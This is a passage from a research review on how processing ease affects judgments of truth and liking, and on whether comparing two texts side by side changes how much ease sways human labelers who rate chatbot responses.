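The gap between the two criteria may instead come from people remembering their earlier ratings. In the table, nearly all of the difference comes from same-day studies, and after longer intervals the two criteria give almost identical results. Someone who gave a statement a 3 ten minutes ago may remember this and give it a 3 again, which would reduce the within-items effect on the same day only. If new statements lose credibility by comparison, it isn't clear why they should stop doing so after a week. The low same-day figure could also be chance, since there are only nine such studies and the length of the interval made no significant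 difference under either criterion.

Asking for a rating at the first encounter may weaken the effect. Henderson and colleagues had participants sort statements by topic first, because thinking about truth too early can make people more skeptical. The 567 people whose data they analyzed then rated repeated and new statements immediately, after a day, after a week and after a month. Repeated statements averaged 4.52 on a seven-point scale and new ones 4.14. The difference shrank as the interval grew, which fits an explanation based on ease, since people should process recently repeated statements most easily.

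Neither criterion shows what happens when every statement in a list is old. Within-items studies come closer, because every statement is new at the first rating, but at the second rating the old statements are usually mixed with new ones. An increase in ratings from 3.5 to 3.8 could therefore reflect the ease of the old statements, their contrast with the new ones, or both.

In Calio and colleagues' first experiment, 166 people completed the procedure twice, about a week apart, and the size of a person's truth effect in one session was a very poor predictor of its size in the next. The same was true of the within-items criterion in a second experiment. They think the measures are probably too unreliable to capture stable differences between people, if such differences exist. A company therefore couldn't use a short test of this kind to find and hire labelers who resist the influence of ease.

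### Clear and noisy drawings

Repetition makes it hard to create a list of equally easy items without revealing where the ease comes from. *Everything's Relative?* (Forster, Gerger and Leder, 2015) avoided this problem by using pictures. Participants saw 96 line drawings of everyday objects, such as an anchor, a dog or a spoon. Each drawing was either clear or covered with random visual noise, and it stayed on the screen for 100, 200, 300 or 400 milliseconds before a mask of pure noise replaced it. Participants rated how much they liked the drawing, from 1 to 7, and how certain they were of their rating.

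In the first experiment, 32 people saw only clear drawings and 32 others saw only noisy ones. In the second, 33 new participants saw half of the drawings clear and half noisy, in random order. Everyone in both experiments saw drawings for varying lengths of time. The averages below combine the four durations in Forster and colleagues' published tables, and the gaps come from the unrounded figures.

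| Rating and design | Noisy drawings | Clear drawings | Gap (clear minus noisy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking, separate groups | 3.92 | 3.77 | −0.16 |
| Liking, same people | 3.23 | 4.26 | 1.03 |
| Certainty, separate groups | 5.36 | 5.73 | 0.37 |
| Certainty, same people | 6.03 | 6.33 | 0.30 |

People who saw only clear drawings liked them no more than people who saw only noisy drawings liked those. Their ratings were slightly lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who saw both kinds preferred the clear drawings by about one point on a seven-point scale. The noise did make perception harder in both experiments. Participants rated the noisy drawings as harder to see even when they had no clear ones to compare them with.

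Forster and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two designs, and the samples differed. The average age was 22.5 in the first experiment and 30.6 in the second, and women made up three quarters of the first sample but about half of the second. Liking also varied more from person to person in the second experiment, with standard deviations of 1.2 to 1.6 instead of 0.7 to 0.9. Perhaps the older group cared more about clarity.

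The effect of viewing time makes this less likely. Time on screen varied within everyone's list in both experiments, so it gives an idea of how each sample responded to ease under the same design. From the shortest to the longest duration, average liking rose by 0.20 in the first experiment and 0.22 in the second. The two samples therefore responded about equally to this kind of ease. They differed in their response to clarity, which only the second sample could compare.

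The effect of viewing time is another reason to doubt that ease explains the full point. Visual noise makes a drawing harder to see, but it is also an ugly flaw. Someone who sees clean and noisy drawings in alternation can dislike the noise itself, however quickly she recognizes the object. A short viewing time is not a flaw in the picture, and its effect was only about a fifth as large. Part of the preference for clear drawings may therefore be a dislike of noise that people develop only when they know the drawings could look better.

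The lists in the first experiment weren't entirely uniform either, because participants who saw only clear drawings still saw some for four times as long as others. Whatever attention they paid to ease may have gone to these differences, so that clarity, which never changed, didn't affect their ratings. Forster and colleagues suggest that clarity wasn't noticeable enough for this group to use it in judging how much they liked the drawings, and that roundness, symmetry or personal taste may have mattered more. They also think that taste or familiarity could outweigh such a subtle effect with more complex material, such as faces or consumer products.

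In the table, clear drawings scored 0.49 higher in the mixed list than in the uniform one, and noisy drawings scored 0.69 lower, which suggests that mixing helped the clear drawings and hurt the noisy ones. These figures compare different samples, so they are less trustworthy than the gaps themselves. Laham and colleagues, however, attributed their effect to the easy stories alone. It is therefore still unclear whether comparison mainly raises ratings of easy items or lowers ratings of difficult ones. In pairwise labeling, this distinction hardly matters for any single choice, since a bonus for the smoother response and a penalty for the clumsier one can produce the same label.

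### Effects without a harder item

Some effects of ease don't need a mixed list. In Forster and colleagues' study, certainty ratings for clear and noisy drawings differed by 0.37 when separate groups saw each kind and by 0.30 when the same people saw both, so comparison doesn't appear to have increased the difference. They conclude that ease increases certainty in either design. The evidence from separate groups is weaker than this suggests, because the difference there fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059), but the pattern is still quite different from the one for liking.

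Familiarity may work the same way. Forster and colleagues knew of only one earlier study that had manipulated fluency both between and within participants, *Fluency effects in recognition memory* by Lanska, Olds and Westerman (2014). It tested how perceptual and conceptual fluency affect people's judgments that they have seen something before. By Forster and colleagues' account, one experiment used each design, and the effects were similar. They take this as a sign that people can use an internal standard for such judgments, as the discrepancy-attribution hypothesis predicts.

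Items in a recognition test are rarely all equally easy, though, because the test normally contains both studied and unstudied words, and people process studied words more easily whatever else the experimenter does. Participants can therefore notice differences in ease even when all their words receive the same treatment. Festag and colleagues' experiment with rare and common words suggests that, even for familiarity, it can matter whether easy and hard items appear together.

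The effect of having to think of two or eight arguments is another apparent exception, since each group does only one of the tasks. But a between-participants design doesn't keep ease constant within a task. For people who have to find eight arguments, the first two come to mind as easily as they do for the other group, and the rest get harder. Similarly, a text in an awkward font is both hard to read and harder than most readers expect when they start.

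For judgments of truth, the evidence from separate groups is mainly the five effect sizes that Ye and colleagues collected, which are too imprecise to show whether ease still matters when every item is equally easy.

### Power, demand and rating scales

A uniform list requires separate groups, and separate groups usually make effects harder to detect. If people's average ratings have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the difference between two groups of n people is

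σ√(2/n).

If n people rate both kinds of item instead, it is

σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n),

where ρ is the correlation between a person's two averages. A generous rater tends to be generous to both kinds, and comparing her with herself removes this from the error. With σ = 0.75, n = 32 and ρ = 0.8, the standard error is about 0.19 for separate groups and 0.08 for a single group. Detecting a true difference of 0.37 standard deviations with 80% probability would take about 115 people in each of two groups. With 30 in each, researchers would miss it about seven times in ten.

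An effect that seems to vanish in a uniform list may therefore still exist but be too small for the experiment to detect. This could explain some of the research, but not the results for drawings. The statistics that Forster and colleagues report imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of clarity on liking of roughly −0.51 to 0.20 when separate groups saw each kind of drawing, and roughly 0.47 to 1.58 when the same people saw both. The intervals don't overlap, and the experiment that found the effect was the less precise one, probably because people varied widely in how much the noise bothered them.

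For a uniform list, the interval rules out an effect of a full point in that sample but just includes an effect of 0.20, which is about how much the longest viewing time added to liking. Winkielman and colleagues could therefore still be right that ease is pleasant in itself. The experiment only suggests that the pleasure adds little to liking when clarity doesn't vary.

Participants might also have guessed what the experimenters wanted, a problem psychologists call demand. Someone who sees alternating clear and noisy drawings can easily work out that the study is about clarity, and may rate the clear ones higher to be helpful. Participants who see only noisy drawings don't get that clue, so demand would produce the same difference between mixed and uniform lists that the relative account predicts.

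The order of the tasks gives some evidence against demand effects. Half of the participants in Forster and colleagues' experiments rated how easy the drawings were to see before rating how much they liked them. That order should have made the purpose more obvious, but it had no significant effect on liking. Forster and colleagues use this to argue that awareness didn't make people correct for ease, and it is equally evidence against the idea that awareness made them exaggerate it. But the second experiment had only about 16 people per order, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

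Demand is an even less convincing explanation for the truth effect. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the effect persists when experimenters warn participants to avoid it. After such a warning, people who wanted to please the experimenter would have tried to rate repeated statements no higher than new ones.

Rating scales are a more serious problem. A number from 1 to 7 has no fixed meaning, and people may adjust how they use the scale to suit the items they see. A participant who sees only clear drawings could give the typical one a 4, and so could a participant who sees only noisy drawings. Their averages would be equal even if the first person enjoyed the drawings more. In that case, ease would affect liking, but the effect would appear in the ratings only with a mixed list, where each person rates both kinds of drawing on the same scale.

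People didn't adjust every scale this way, since the same two groups gave different ratings when asked how easy the drawings were to see. But it may be simpler to judge in absolute terms how hard a picture is to make out than how much one likes a drawing of a spoon, so ratings of liking could depend more on the rest of the list. Experimenters could reduce this problem by showing every group the same few reference drawings first, although these would introduce another comparison.

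Labelers who rate single responses could adjust their scales in the same way. Suppose one labeler rates only responses from a model that writes smoothly, and another only those from a clumsier model. If each treats the typical response in her batch as a 5, as she may, the average ratings wouldn't show the difference in ease. They also wouldn't show a difference in accuracy if one model were consistently more accurate and the labelers noticed. Seeing the responses side by side would make both differences affect the ratings more, but their relative weight might stay the same.

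The experiments above can't show whether ease still matters when every item is equally easy, because the researchers deliberately excluded quality as a factor. Calio and colleagues, for example, selected statements whose average ratings in a pretest were between 3.04 and 4.00 on a six-point scale. Henderson and colleagues reanalyzed data from an earlier truth-effect experiment and found no detectable effect of whether the statements were actually true.

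## Does context change the feeling of ease or only its use?

People liked clear drawings more than noisy ones only when they saw both kinds. Seeing both could have changed how easy each drawing felt, how much people relied on that feeling, or only the numbers they chose to report their liking.

The idea that context changes the feeling goes back to Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory. In this theory, people get used to the average of what they have recently encountered and experience new things relative to it, so a suitcase feels heavier after several light bags. On this contrast account, a clear paragraph actually feels easier after several muddled ones.

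On the cue account, the paragraph feels just as easy as it would anywhere else, but the reader relies on the feeling more. Hansen and Wänke support this view, arguing that people use ease in their judgments when it departs from a standard, whatever its absolute level. People notice changes more readily than constants, and changes are also more likely to be informative. If every statement on a list is equally easy, readers can't use ease to separate the true statements from the false ones.

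On the scale account, neither the feeling nor people's reliance on it changes. Context only affects how they turn an impression into a rating.

### How a scale can produce the effect

Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory is the best-known version of the scale account. It treats a rating as a compromise between two habits. People divide the range of items they have seen into equal parts, and they also try to use each number on the scale about equally often. The position of an item on the scale, from 0 to 1, is

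J = wR + (1 − w)F

R is the item's position between the lowest and highest items in the context, F is the share of items that rank below it, and w sets the relative weights of R and F. On a seven-point scale, the rating is 1 + 6J.

Suppose noisy drawings give people between 4 and 6 units of pleasure, and clear ones between 7 and 9, spread evenly. Someone who sees only noisy drawings rates a typical one, which gives 5 units, as a 4 because it falls in the middle of her range. Someone who sees only clear drawings also gives a typical one a 4, for the same reason, though it gives her 8 units. In a mixed list, the range runs from 4 to 9 units. With w at one half, the typical clear drawing is now rated about 5.7 and the typical noisy one about 2.4. The ratings differ by more than three points, although each drawing gives as much pleasure as before.

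According to *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction*, the theory is the only one that consistently explains all the results on salary satisfaction. The paper also suggests that people with different incomes use different contexts, so they evidently bring standards from outside the experiment.

Range-frequency effects may reflect changes in how people perceive items as well as in how they label them. In *A formal analysis of ratings of physical attractiveness* (Wedell, Parducci and Geiselman, 1987), people rated the same face higher when most of the other faces in a series were less attractive, and giving them more numbers to choose from did not weaken this contrast. When the faces came in pairs, though, the contrast between one pair and the next was larger on a 5-point scale than on a 101-point scale, so part of that contrast may come from having too few numbers to choose from. In *The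 effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, people judged how similar colors were without putting them into categories, and their judgments still changed when 90% of the colors came from one category.

In their pure forms, the three accounts make these predictions about what happens when ease varies:

| Account | Felt ease | Ratings of liking or truth | Choice between two items |
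|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Differences grow | Differences grow | People choose the easier item more often |
| Cue | No change | Differences grow | People choose the easier item more often |
| Scale | The feeling stays the same, but ratings of it spread out | Differences grow | No change |

All three accounts predict the same ratings of liking and truth, so experiments with mixed lists can't distinguish them. A choice is more informative because it doesn't involve a rating scale. If a person likes one drawing more than another, stretching the scale won't change which one she picks.

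### Felt ease in clear and noisy drawings

Forster and colleagues also asked participants how easy each drawing was to perceive. The table shows the average ratings across the four viewing times, with higher numbers meaning easier.

| Design | Noisy drawings | Clear drawings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | 5.32 | 6.17 | 0.86 |
| Same people | 5.20 | 6.72 | 1.52 |

A pure cue account predicts the same gap in both rows, but the gap was 0.66 points larger when people saw both kinds of drawing. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.2 for this increase. The increase is probably real but could be small, and the two samples differed in age and sex.

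The contrast and scale accounts both predict a larger gap between clear and noisy drawings. They also predict that noisy drawings will seem harder next to clear ones, but nearly all of the increase in the gap came from the clear drawings. Ratings of the clear drawings were already close to the maximum of 7, so their true increase may have been larger.

Task order gives a little more support for an effect on the noisy drawings. Among people who saw both kinds, those who rated ease in the second half of the session rated the noisy drawings as harder than those who rated ease first. They had already seen every drawing once, which should have made the noisy ones easier. Perhaps they had become used to the clear ones. But each order had only about 16 people, and a change in how they used the scale would produce the same ratings.

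The viewing-time results suggest more specifically that context changes how people use the rating scale. Between the shortest and longest times, rated ease rose by 0.56 points when clarity was constant and by only 0.30 when it varied. Range-frequency theory can explain this, since variation in clarity widens the range being rated, so differences in viewing time take up less of the scale. The scale's upper limit of 7 can't be the whole explanation, because the rise also shrank for noisy drawings, from 0.59 to 0.32, and their ratings were well below 7. The effect of viewing time on liking stayed at about 0.2. If the feelings of ease had become more alike, that effect would probably have shrunk too.

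Changes in felt ease also can't easily account for the results on liking. When the same people saw both levels of clarity, a gap of 1.52 in felt ease came with a gap of 1.03 in liking. If liking rose in proportion to felt ease, the felt-ease gap of 0.86 between the separate groups should have come with a liking gap of about 0.6, but the upper limit of the confidence interval for the liking gap was 0.20. In the same experiment, viewing time changed felt ease less than clarity did, yet it affected liking. People in the separate groups seem to have felt the difference in clarity without using it to judge liking, as the cue account predicts.

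Forster and colleagues argue that clarity wasn't noticeable enough in that experiment. As support, they cite the larger effect size of viewing time on felt ease (a partial eta squared of 0.38, compared with 0.20 for clarity). But these effect sizes aren't directly comparable. Each person saw all four viewing times but only one level of clarity, so differences between people count as error for clarity but not for viewing time. In scale points, clarity made the larger difference.

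Participants might still not have noticed clarity until the experimenters asked about it. Unkelbach and Greifeneder compare ease to a full stomach, which people can report when asked even if they weren't thinking about it. Asking about felt ease could therefore reveal a difference that didn't affect the liking ratings. But half of the participants answered the ease question before rating their liking, and clarity had no detectable effect on their ratings either. This is some evidence that ease affects liking only when people find it informative as well as notice it.

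Outside the drawing experiments, the evidence on whether feelings drive judgments is mixed. Hansen and Wänke's participants reported similar ease whether or not they had expected it, but their attitudes differed, which favors the cue account. *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning*, by Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm, examines how people come to like something because it appears with pleasant things. In two preregistered experiments with 392 participants, changing how easy it felt to remember these pairings did not change liking.

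A change in felt ease can sometimes be enough to change liking, though. In *Do I really feel it?*, Forster, Fabi and Leder (2015) attached electrodes to participants' fingers and told them that the machine measured how easily they processed each drawing. In fact, it recorded nothing and the feedback was random. Among the 55 people in the first experiment, all of whom believed the feedback, drawings with "easy" feedback scored 0.46 points higher on felt ease and 0.20 higher on liking than drawings with "hard" feedback. When the experimenters reversed the meaning of the feedback curves in a second experiment, the pattern was similar but weaker. Participants may partly have repeated the feedback when they rated ease, but they received no feedback about liking.

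A combination of the accounts fits this evidence better than any one alone. People can feel ease without a comparison, and variation in ease makes them more likely to use it in their judgments. The larger gap in reported ease could come from contrast, from how people use the rating scale, or from both.

### Learning what ease means

On the cue account, how people use ease should also depend on what they think it means. A good way to test this is to train people to interpret ease as the opposite of what they usually take it to mean, because a stronger feeling of ease should only strengthen its usual effect, not reverse it.

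Unkelbach reversed the effect of ease on memory judgments in *The Learned Interpretation of Cognitive Fluency* (2006). In one experiment, participants judged whether they had seen names before and got feedback on whether they were right. For some of them, the easily legible names were usually new. In a later test, legibility was unrelated to whether a name was old, but these participants still tended to call the legible names new. Another experiment, in which the difficulty came from mentally rotating shapes or symbols, produced the same reversal.

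The participants could have learned a rule about colors without attending to ease. Unkelbach's later experiment on truth makes this less likely, because its participants applied what they had learned about print contrast to repetition. But Vogel and colleagues describe a follow-up by Silva and colleagues in which the test statements varied in both contrast and repetition. Participants reversed their use of contrast but still treated repetition as a sign of truth. People can apparently learn to distrust only one kind of ease when both are present.

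What people are told can also change how they interpret ease or difficulty. Winkielman and Schwarz (2001) asked participants to recall either 4 or 12 events from childhood. If participants had heard that happy memories fade quickly, those with the easier task of recalling 4 events judged their childhoods less happy than those who recalled 12. If they had heard that unhappy memories fade quickly, those with the easier task judged their childhoods happier.

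The question people are asked also affects how they use ease. Mandler, Nakamura and Van Zandt (1987) showed people two gray shapes, one of which they had seen before. Some people had to say which shape they liked better, others which was brighter and others which was darker. In each case they tended to choose the familiar shape. Ease can therefore affect judgment without a rating scale, but the experiment doesn't show that seeing the two shapes together made the effect stronger.

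Feedback could teach a labeler either to distrust polish or to rely on it. If a reviewer repeatedly corrects her for choosing polished answers that turn out to be wrong, she may learn that polish is weak evidence of accuracy. But if most of the polished answers she sees are also accurate, she has good reason to trust polish, and it will mislead her only when an answer's polish doesn't match its accuracy.

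### When the source of ease is obvious

People may stop relying on a feeling of ease when they can explain it by something irrelevant, which psychologists call discounting. According to Yahalom and Schul (2016), this can happen either when people attribute the ease to an outside source or when another conspicuous explanation occurs to them.

Schwarz and colleagues (1991) found that people disregard how hard it is to recall examples when they can attribute the difficulty to an outside source. They asked participants to recall 6 or 12 times they had been assertive or unassertive. Normally, people who struggle to find 12 examples of assertiveness conclude that they aren't very assertive. The effect disappeared when the experimenters said that background music was affecting how easily examples came to mind.

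Oppenheimer (2004) asked people how common various surnames were. Names such as Nixon and Lennon come to mind easily, but participants judged them less common than names that weren't famous. They seem to have recognized on their own that fame was the reason for the ease, and then overcorrected for it.

Comparing two items could make people more likely to discount ease, because it shows them what differs. The drawings don't fit this prediction, since people who saw both kinds had more reason to notice the noise but used clarity more. The false feedback in *Do I really feel it?* drew attention to ease on two-thirds of the trials and still affected liking. Perhaps people can notice ease without considering it irrelevant. Noise is part of a drawing, so a person who dislikes it has nothing to correct for, whereas background music is irrelevant to how assertive she is.

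A response can be easier to read because of its font or because its sentences are clearer. A labeler who sees that the font is the only reason might discount the difference. If the sentences are clearer, she may reasonably count that as quality, but she will find it harder to recognize that they have also made her more confident about the facts.

### Contrast or assimilation

Neighboring items can also make judgments more alike, an effect called assimilation. Shen, Jiang and Adaval (2009), in *Contrast and Assimilation Effects of Processing Fluency*, summarize three experiments in which people read a movie review in an easy or difficult font and then an advertisement in an easy one. People evaluated the advertised product more favorably after the difficult review, which is a contrast effect. This contrast appeared when they concentrated on the review but not when they had to form an impression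 of the web page, probably because they paid attention to the fonts when judging the page.

Another of the experiments drew participants' attention to the fonts by having them rate them after evaluating one product. Participants then read a second review and advertisement. The contrast effect appeared for the first product but not the second. This looks like discounting, although by then participants had also had more practice reading difficult fonts.

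In the third experiment, a difficult movie review made people like popcorn less when the popcorn advertisement suggested eating it while watching the movie. Without that suggestion, the usual contrast appeared. In a longer article with the same title, Shen, Jiang and Adaval (2010) report five studies and conclude that the unpleasantness of difficult reading transfers to the second product when people see both products as part of one experience.

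This could also happen with two responses to the same prompt, because they are closely connected. Research on faces gives another reason to expect it. When Wedell and colleagues showed faces in pairs, a face got lower ratings beside a less attractive face, the opposite of what happened with faces shown one at a time. *Context effects on the perceived physical attractiveness of faces* describes similar assimilation with three faces in a row, whether or not the experimenters presented the people as associated. Both studies compared a face's ratings with different companions, so neither shows how far those ratings moved from what the face would have received alone.

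If assimilation draws together the impressions behind a choice, it should make the choice less predictable. Suppose two responses would score 6 and 5 when judged separately. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people would choose the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time. If seeing the responses together moves the scores to 5.7 and 5.3, this falls to about 60%. Assimilation alone would not reverse the order. It would weaken the influence of ease relative to quality only if it affected ease more than quality.

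Whether labelers would show assimilation or contrast is hard to predict. Cunha and Shulman (2011), in *Assimilation and Contrast in Price Evaluations*, found contrast when people were trying to tell products apart, in that reducing the lowest price made the other products seem more expensive. A labeler choosing between two responses is also trying to tell them apart. But according to Meyers-Levy and Sternthal (1993), in *A two-factor explanation of assimilation and contrast effects*, contrast requires people to think hard about items from categories with little overlap. Two answers to one question overlap heavily, and a labeler may be too tired to think hard. None of these studies involved choosing between two texts, so they don't show which influence would be stronger.

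Context can also change how strongly people prefer one item to another. *Attractiveness difference magnitude affected by context, range, and categorization* reports that judged differences in attractiveness between faces depended on the other faces and on how people grouped them, and attributes this to changes in attention. The effects disappeared when the attractive faces differed more from the unattractive ones, so context may matter most when differences are small.

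### Two texts on one screen

If mixed lists only changed how people used numbers, as the scale account holds, experiments with them would not be evidence about whether ease matters more when a labeler simply chooses between two texts. Scale effects could still occur if the labeler also had to say how much better her preferred response was, since she would need to decide what counts as "slightly" or "much" better.

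The contrast account does apply when a labeler compares two responses, and a single text can be enough to set a standard, as the movie review did. A labeler normally reads one response before the other. A smooth response should feel easier after a clumsy one than it would alone, and a clumsy response should feel harder after a smooth one. Both orders favor the smooth response, so randomizing the order would not remove the effect.

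The cue account doesn't require either text to feel easier or harder in a pair than it does alone. The labeler only has to notice the difference in ease and treat it as a sign of quality. To separate the two accounts, researchers could measure felt ease as well as choices, preferably with fixed reference passages so that the ease scale means the same thing in both settings. If each text feels as easy in a pair as it does alone, but felt ease predicts choices better than it predicts separate quality ratings, the cue account would be the better explanation.

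## What changes when two options are judged together rather than alone?

A labeler with two responses on her screen can look back and forth between them, which participants in the mixed-list experiments usually couldn't do. Decision researchers call this joint evaluation, as opposed to separate evaluation, in which people judge each option by itself. They have studied joint evaluation since the early 1990s, mostly with consumer goods, job candidates and sums of money. People who see two options together sometimes prefer a different one than people who judge them separately.

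### Two used dictionaries

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine they were studying music and wanted to buy a used music dictionary for between $10 and $50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the newer-looking one and $20 for the larger one. Students who saw both offered an average of $19 for the newer-looking one and $27 for the larger one.

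The preference among students who saw only one dictionary is uncertain, because the $4 difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). The effect of seeing both is much clearer (p < 0.001). Hsee measured this effect by subtracting the average price gap among students who saw one dictionary from the gap among those who saw both. The result is (27 − 19) − (20 − 24) = 12, so comparison shifted the gap by $12 in favor of the larger dictionary.

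Hsee's explanation is that one feature is harder to judge alone than the other. Most students don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but they all know that a torn cover is bad. Someone who sees only one dictionary therefore judges it mainly by its condition. Seeing both reveals that one has twice as many entries as the other. According to the evaluability hypothesis, comparing options shifts influence toward features that are hard to judge alone and away from those that are easy to judge alone.

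Here, a value is "hard to judge" if people understand it but don't know how good it is. For example, a traveler may understand that a hotel room costs $50 a night but not know whether that is a good price in a country she has never visited.

Li and Hsee (2019) point out in *Beyond preference reversal* that a reversal like the one with the dictionaries can't show which feature changed in importance. When students compared the dictionaries, the number of entries may have counted for more, the torn cover for less, or both. The same problem would arise if labelers favored the smoother of two responses only when they saw them together, because ease could have gained influence or accuracy could have lost it.

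### What people need to know to judge something alone

In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) tested how knowledge affects judgments of a single option. They asked 294 students to rate a college applicant's potential from 0 to 10, based on her score on an unfamiliar exam. Each student saw one score between 1,100 and 1,400 and knew that higher scores were better.

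Students who knew nothing else about the exam rated the highest score only 0.7 points above the lowest. When students knew that the average score was 1,250, the difference was 2.3 points, mostly between scores of 1,200 and 1,300. These students could tell whether a score was good, but not how good it was. When students knew the best and worst possible scores, the difference was 5.3 points.

This kind of knowledge can also remove a preference reversal. Hsee asked 202 students to price two CD changers (players that hold several discs). One had a distortion rating of .003% and held 5 discs, and the other had a rating of .01% and held 20. All the students knew that less distortion meant better sound. Some also learned that ratings on the market ranged from .002% to .012%.

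| What students knew about distortion | What they saw | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower is better | Both players | $228 | $204 |
| Lower is better | One player | $212 | $256 |
| Lower is better, and the range | Both players | $222 | $186 |
| Lower is better, and the range | One player | $222 | $177 |

When students weren't told the range of sound quality on the market, those who saw only one player offered more for the 20-disc player, while those who saw both offered more for the one with better sound. When students were told the range, both groups offered more for the player with better sound. Most of the change came from students who saw only the 20-disc player, because they now knew that its sound was close to the worst on the market.

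Hsee also made both features hard to judge. Participants priced televisions with ratings for picture clarity and warranty, and at first both ratings were just numbers. There was no reversal until they learned that the warranty rating was a length in months. So if labelers find ease and quality equally hard to judge alone, comparing texts may not change the relative weight they give each.

People can value a smaller amount of something good more than a larger amount when they judge each alone, but prefer the larger amount when they see both. Hsee (1998) found that people shown only 7 ounces of ice cream in an overfilled cup would pay more than people shown only 8 ounces in an underfilled cup. People shown both servings would pay more for the 8 ounces. He concluded that separate judgments often depend on what is easy to judge rather than what is important.

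Some reversals have a competing explanation. Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992) asked people to imagine settling a dispute with a neighbor. When people compared two settlements, 75% preferred getting $600 while the neighbor got $800 to an equal split of $500 each. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split as more acceptable. Hsee and colleagues think preferences reversed because equal treatment is easier to judge alone than a sum of money.

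Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni (1998) proposed instead that people follow what they want when they judge one option alone, and give more weight to what they think they should consider when they compare options. If labelers would like an easy read but think they should consider accuracy, they would give accuracy more weight when comparing two texts. Hsee and colleagues object that it is often hard to say in advance which features people "want" and which they "should" consider. The proposal also doesn't explain why a reversal disappears when people are told the range of distortion ratings.

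### Small differences side by side

The student who saw both dictionaries learned something useful, but comparison can also draw attention to differences that hardly matter. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems on campus. Some saw four sales figures together and predicted how happy they would be with each, on a scale from 1 to 9. The others saw only one figure.

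| Copies sold | Saw all four figures | Saw only this figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who saw one sales figure were about equally happy with 80, 160 or 240 copies, while those who saw all four figures, including zero, expected every additional 80 copies to make a considerable difference. Hsee and Zhang call this distinction bias, in which people who compare options overestimate how much a difference in amount will matter to someone who experiences only one of them. People don't usually overestimate the difference between good and bad, such as selling some copies and none. In this experiment, that difference was smaller among students who saw all four figures.

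The rating scale may explain part of this. Students who had to fit four outcomes onto nine points spread them out fairly evenly, as range-frequency theory predicts. That alone would widen the gaps among the three good outcomes and narrow the gap between 0 and 80.

Another of their experiments is less open to this objection because it involved a real choice. Some students in China chose between writing about a failure while eating a 15-gram chocolate and writing about a success while eating a 5-gram one, and 65% picked the failure and the larger chocolate. Other students did one of the tasks without knowing about the alternative. They were much happier writing about a success, and the size of the chocolate made no significant difference to how much they enjoyed it.

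In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the experiments with 824 online participants. They replicated the result with the poems but not a similar one with lists of positive and negative words, and described the support for distinction bias as mixed.

Hsee and Zhang also found an exception. When they replaced the sales figures with grades from a professor, students gave almost the same ratings whether they saw one grade or all of them, because students know how good a B is without comparing it to other grades.

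*General Evaluability Theory* (2010) extends this work beyond preference reversals. The theory is meant to specify when people react differently to different values of something they care about, such as an income, a gas price or a temperature, and when they misjudge how sensitive they or others will be. According to *When Is More Better?*, people are less sensitive to amounts when they rely on feeling instead of calculation, when they can't judge an amount on its own, or when they see one option at a time. A labeler who rates a single response by how it felt to read could meet all three conditions.

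Comparing two texts should make labelers more sensitive to ease if people need a reference point to judge it, as drivers need to know other prices to tell whether gas is expensive. But if people can judge ease without a reference point, as they can tell that a room is too hot, labelers will respond to it whether they see one text or two.

It is unclear whether developers should want joint or separate evaluation. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, notes that the experiments don't establish whether either one is reliable. Joint evaluation seems better for choosing a dictionary. But Hsee and Zhang describe a man who compared two sets of speakers in a shop and bought the ugly set because it sounded slightly better. At home, their looks annoyed him so much that he moved them to the basement. Chatbot users usually see one response at a time, so labelers who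 compare responses may give weight to small differences that users would never notice.

### The case for a larger influence of ease

None of these experiments varied how easy something was to read, so the theory predicts nothing about ease without additional premises. Under one set of premises, it predicts an advantage for the easier response.

1. When people compare options, a feature gains influence to the extent that they find it hard to judge alone.
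2. A labeler who reads one response has no clear standard for how easy it ought to be.
3. She can judge the accuracy and completeness of a single response better than she can judge its ease.
4. When she sees two responses, she notices which is easier and counts this in its favor.

If all four are true, comparison raises the influence of ease relative to quality.

Forster and colleagues' results with drawings give some support to the claim that people lack a standard for judging how easy something is to process. Participants who saw only noisy drawings didn't like them any less. Similarly, students who knew how many entries a dictionary had didn't know whether that was a lot.

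The claim that accuracy is easier to judge alone is much weaker, because a labeler who reads a confident paragraph about drug interactions may have no idea whether it is right. The last premise, from Hsee and colleagues, is that people care about a feature and know which direction is better. That is reasonable for sound quality but isn't safe for fluency, since a labeler might take the harder text to be more thorough, or notice that only its font makes it hard to read.

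Distinction bias also leads to this conclusion. If both responses are readable, they differ in ease only by degree, and comparison would exaggerate the difference. If one contains a serious error that the labeler can spot, the difference is between good and bad, and she would have penalized the error even without a comparison. But quality often varies by degree too. One answer may give slightly more detail, and comparison would exaggerate that as well.

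### The case for a larger influence of quality

The opposite argument also begins with the evaluability hypothesis.

1. When people compare options, a feature gains influence to the extent that they find it hard to judge alone.
2. Labelers have read enough in their lives to recognize a clumsy text without seeing a better one.
3. They often can't tell from a single response what it has left out or got wrong.
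4. A second response to the same prompt reveals some of these problems.

On these premises, comparison raises the influence of quality relative to ease.

The dictionary example fits this argument better. The torn cover is a flaw in presentation, the number of entries is a matter of substance, and people gave substance more weight when they compared the two dictionaries. Suppose one response lists four side effects of a drug and another lists six. A labeler who reads only the shorter list may not notice that anything is missing, but she can hardly overlook the omission when she sees both.

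Winkielman and colleagues' view that smooth processing is pleasant in itself would also support this argument. Experience should help too, because labelers who read hundreds of responses learn how easy responses usually are to read, much as Hsee's students learned the range of distortion ratings, and can apply this to any new prompt. Knowing which claims about tax law are accurate, however, doesn't help them judge an answer about side effects.

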